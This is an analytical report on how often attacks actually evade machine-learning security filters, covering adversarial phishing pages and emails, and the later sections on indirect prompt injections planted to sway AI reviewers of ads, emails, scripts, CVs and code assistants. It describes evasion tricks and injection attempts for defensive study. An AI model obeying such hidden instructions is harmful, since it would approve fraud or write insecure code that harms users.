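Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded a working detector of this kind. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, date these pages to July 2022 and report that the detector, owned by a security company, missed over 9,000 pages in one month. A page counts as evasive only if someone examines it and recognises a trick, so dividing 100 by 9,000 doesn't give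 the share of misses caused by deliberate evasion.

The tricks took little effort. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists 11 of them with counts. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25), blurring the logo (23), cropping (20) and leaving out the name (16). The counts add up to 147, so if they cover the same 100 pages, some pages used more than one trick. According to the same entry, the pages evaded only the classifier that judges appearance, and other parts of the company's system caught them.

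*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) explains that the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* refers to the failure to find any attacker who had used the standard laboratory method. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says the same about systems that look for intruders in network traffic. An outsider can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. Many features of network traffic also depend on one another, so the attacker can't change them freely. The paper considers simple changes, made without any knowledge of the model, more practical.

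The absence of known cases is only moderate evidence, since an analyst who finds an odd-looking logo can't easily tell whether a person or an algorithm altered it. But attackers also have a good reason to prefer simple changes, because these often work better. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered the logos on the pages of 110 brands and paired the pages with lookalike addresses. The table shows how often two published detectors still recognised the pages as phishing.

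| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Perturbed by projected gradient descent | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Lower case changed to capitals or the reverse | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Colours replaced | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

An attacker can delete the logo in seconds without knowing anything about the detector. Comparing this with the gradient method is slightly unfair, because that method is meant to keep the logo looking the same, and a page without a logo may deceive fewer people.

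### What a missed page proves

Ji and colleagues also ran published detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages they had collected between July 2021 and July 2023 from addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Phishpedia caught 70.5% of them and wrongly flagged 16.2% of 2,500 snapshots of legitimate sites. PhishIntention caught 52.7% and flagged none of the legitimate snapshots. A third detector, PhishZoo, caught 86.3% but also flagged 93.9% of the legitimate snapshots, too many for practical use.

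The researchers then examined 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 from each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, 35% to 76% of the misses involved a visible difference from the genuine design, such as a changed colour, added text or a missing logo.

These shares don't measure how often phishers deliberately evaded detection. An outdated logo was the most common visible difference in the pages that PhishIntention and Phishpedia missed, appearing in 15.4% and 19.4% of them respectively, but the phisher may have just copied an old page. The detectors also did worse on brands they had never learned. Phishpedia caught 88.0% of the pages that imitated familiar brands, against 70.5% of all pages. Isolating the effect of evasion would require knowing how often each detector misses undisguised phishing pages, and nobody knows which of these pages are undisguised.

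Ji and colleagues see possible signs of more sophisticated attacks in logos that looked almost right but scored just below the alarm threshold. In one group of 206 such misses by Phishpedia, 190 had similarity scores between 0.60 and the threshold of 0.83. This is weak evidence, because any near-copy that the detector compared and missed must have scored below the threshold, and the range is wide enough to include many accidental differences.

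A phishing page that evades the detector still has to deceive a person. Yuan and colleagues showed ordinary phishing pages to 235 people and evasive ones to another 235. Some of the evasive pages were real ones from the collection of 100, and the researchers had made the rest. People recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing, so evading the detector probably left some attackers with fewer victims. Three of the four kinds of page the researchers made deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing. People noticed the fourth kind, which had added typing errors, more often.

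All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so people who aren't expecting phishing would presumably recognise fewer pages of every kind. The study also drew its real evasive pages from only 28 of the 100, because the rest imitated brands it didn't cover.

### Emails that reached the inbox

The best figures on how often attacks get through come from Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*. They studied malicious emails that passed the commercial filters at five companies between January and October 2024. Employees had reported the emails, and security experts had confirmed they were malicious.

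The companies receive over 60 million emails a month, and their filters stop 17% of them. Employees report about 14,000 of the delivered messages each month, of which 3.7% turn out to be malicious and 61.3% spam. That is roughly 500 reported malicious messages a month, or about one in every 100,000 emails delivered. Including spam, about 9,100 unwanted messages a month are known to get through, while the filters stop about 10.2 million, so the known miss rate is about 0.09%.

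This rate is a minimum, because people who ignored a message or fell for it didn't report it. If employees reported only one unwanted message in ten, the true rate would be about 0.9%. The rate also doesn't measure how often deliberate evasion succeeds, since most of the 10.2 million messages were presumably crude, with little effort made to disguise them.

Of the 5,181 malicious messages in the sample, 1,551 led to a working page with a fake login form. About half of the malicious messages contained no link and tried to start a conversation, for example about an unpaid bill. The table lists some of the techniques in the sample.

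| Technique | Messages |
|---|---|
| A commercial check for bots (Cloudflare Turnstile) in front of the phishing page | 943 |
| Many blank lines and long random text after the fraudulent request | at least 270 |
| Slightly shifted colours on the whole page | 103 |
| A one-time password needed to open the page | 47 |
| A malformed QR code that phones can read but some filters can't | 35 |

Only some of these are crafted inputs in this report's sense. A bot check keeps the security scanner away from the phishing page, so the classifier never receives the harmful material and can't misclassify it. The malformed QR code exploits an ordinary bug in the software that extracts addresses. The random text is a closer match, using much the same trick as the "good words" of 2004.

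The shifted colours come closest to a laboratory perturbation. The attackers rotated every colour by four degrees on the colour wheel, a subtle change that might confuse a detector comparing appearances. It did not affect the researchers' own comparison tool, which works mainly on shades of grey.

Boulila and colleagues couldn't see inside the commercial filters, so they don't know which technique, if any, got a given message through. They did test the QR codes directly, and in April 2024 two of three leading email security products missed the link. Both have since been fixed. Many of the messages may instead have got through because the median phishing site appeared in just one reported email, which gives a filter very little to learn from. The attackers had also registered their sites a median of 24 days before sending the email, probably because filters are more likely to flag new sites.

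### Text addressed to AI reviewers

Since companies began using language models to review advertisements, emails and code, some attackers have started putting instructions for the model in the material it reviews. These indirect prompt injections are meant to evade a filter. Reports of attempts are now fairly common, but there is little good evidence that any of them worked.

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first reported a case in December 2025 and described it again in March 2026. A web page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Its code contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. The attacker made some of the text invisible, encoded some and wrote some in several languages.

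Making 24 attempts probably helps less than it might seem, because a model that ignores one such instruction will probably ignore similar ones. The extra hidden text also gives a defender more to find.

Unit 42 calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertising review in a heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advertising checker. The case is therefore evidence only of an attempt. It is unknown whether any company used an AI system to review the page or, if so, what the system decided.

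Of the planted instructions Unit 42 detected on the web, 9.5% were meant to get past content moderation. The description of the accompanying chart gives 5.5%, but its shares add up to only 95.5%, so the higher figure is probably right. The largest group, at 28.6%, was meant only to make a model produce something irrelevant. Google also found many harmless pranks when it searched the public web in 2026. Its Gemini model classified the intent of suspicious text, and people then checked the results. Google acknowledges that the search could miss uncommon kinds of injection. It might also miss the most effective ones, because text that misled Gemini about its purpose might never have reached the human reviewers.

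Sublime Security, which sells email protection, published examples of phishing emails containing hidden text meant for AI-based security tools. One, disguised as a health insurance announcement, hid the text in an apparently empty space at the bottom. The company says it flagged another anyway because of signs such as brand impersonation, urgent language and an unfamiliar sender. A filter that weighs such evidence separately from the hidden text is harder to mislead, but a vendor's own examples don't show how often its product fails.

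Attackers have also put instructions to AI scanners in malicious programs. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company, which checks the scripts customers upload to its computers for abuse, found some written to manipulate its detection systems this way. Cloudflare then added misleading comments to scripts it already knew were harmful, to test how the comments affected various language models. The March discovery shows that attackers use the method, but not that it let any harmful script escape detection.

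Job applicants have also hidden requests to hire them in their CVs, and academics have hidden text in papers to influence reviews. Unit 42 groups these with other low-impact or anecdotal cases and describes no one who got a job or a publication this way. A glowing review of a paper with a hidden prompt would be weak evidence by itself that the prompt worked, since the paper might be good. If the reviewer admits to having used AI, an editor could test the prompt's effect by running the same AI review several times with the hidden text and several times without it.

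### Coded speech

Coded speech on social platforms is much easier to observe because its users want other people to understand it. Many write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide". Some use coded speech to disguise abuse, while others use it to discuss suicide prevention or the news without a filter hiding their posts.

Observers usually can't tell whether the coded wording was necessary. People guess at a platform's rules from posts that disappeared or drew few views, and the plain word might have passed too. The 5,002 Chinese posts behind *EvoHarmBench* are better evidence than most, since each had passed a platform's moderation before a user complained about it. But researchers can't tell from user complaints how many similar posts the platform blocked or how many passed unreported.

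### How the record distorts success rates

Defenders find failed attacks more easily than successful ones. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If defenders notice half of the failures but only 5% of the successes, they record 450 failures and 5 successes. The success rate in their records is about 1%, while the true rate is 10%.

Records based on complaints have the opposite bias. Every email that Boulila and colleagues studied had already passed the filters, so the success rate within the sample is necessarily 100%. They could compare these emails with total mail only because the companies also disclosed how much they receive. Unit 42's percentages describe the aims of the injections it detected. They don't show what share of web pages contain an injection or how many AI systems read those pages. A rise in reported cases from one year to the next could mean more attacks,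 better detection or more interest in the subject.

Security vendors also choose what to publish. They gain from showing alarming attacks that their products caught, and have little reason to publicise those that got through. The phishing studies are more informative partly because companies gave researchers access to their failures. Even then, Boulila and colleagues couldn't name the email products they tested, for legal reasons.

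### The search for induced insecure code

As of October 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a crafted input leading a coding assistant to write a security flaw that then shipped in real software. *XOXO* describes the nearest documented example, a staged demonstration in which renaming a variable led GitHub Copilot to write an insecure database query, which nobody shipped.

Two other kinds of incident are easy to confuse with induced insecure code. In the first, planted text makes an agent run a command or send out a password. The harm comes from what the agent does, and the software it was writing may be sound. In the second, which is common, an assistant writes a flaw that may be just as dangerous, but no attacker induced it.

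A real case of induced insecure code would be hard to recognise because the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake. Both people and models often omit a check on a visitor's input, for example. Whoever finds the flaw will normally fix it without asking which files the coding assistant had read months earlier.

Even finding the planted text next to the flaw wouldn't settle the matter. Let $p_0$ be the rate of flawed code without the text and $p_1$ the rate with it. If the text never prevents a flaw, the share of flaws in attacked code that it actually caused is

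$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

In the INSEC experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the attack raised the rate of insecure code from 22% to 73%, so it caused about 70% of the flaws and the rest would have appeared anyway. A weaker attack that raised the rate from 30% to 42% would have caused only 29% of the flaws, so a flaw found beside planted text would probably have appeared without it.

An investigator could do better by repeating the original request with and without the planted text. At INSEC's rates, 20 runs of each would produce about 15 flaws with the text and 4 without it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the investigator would need the exact context that the assistant received and the same version of the model. None of the assistants examined in *XOXO* let programmers log that context, and providers regularly replace their models. The investigator would also have to show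 that someone planted the text deliberately, since an innocent comment or variable name can have the same effect.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that the attack is rare. It might still be rare, for two reasons. An attacker who can change a shared project may be able to insert a flaw directly, without relying on an assistant. Assistants also produce so many flaws unprompted that an attacker may find it easier to look for those than to induce new ones. Both reasons apply less to an attacker who wants a flaw in a particular project and can only reach it through text that the assistant reads, such as a bug report.
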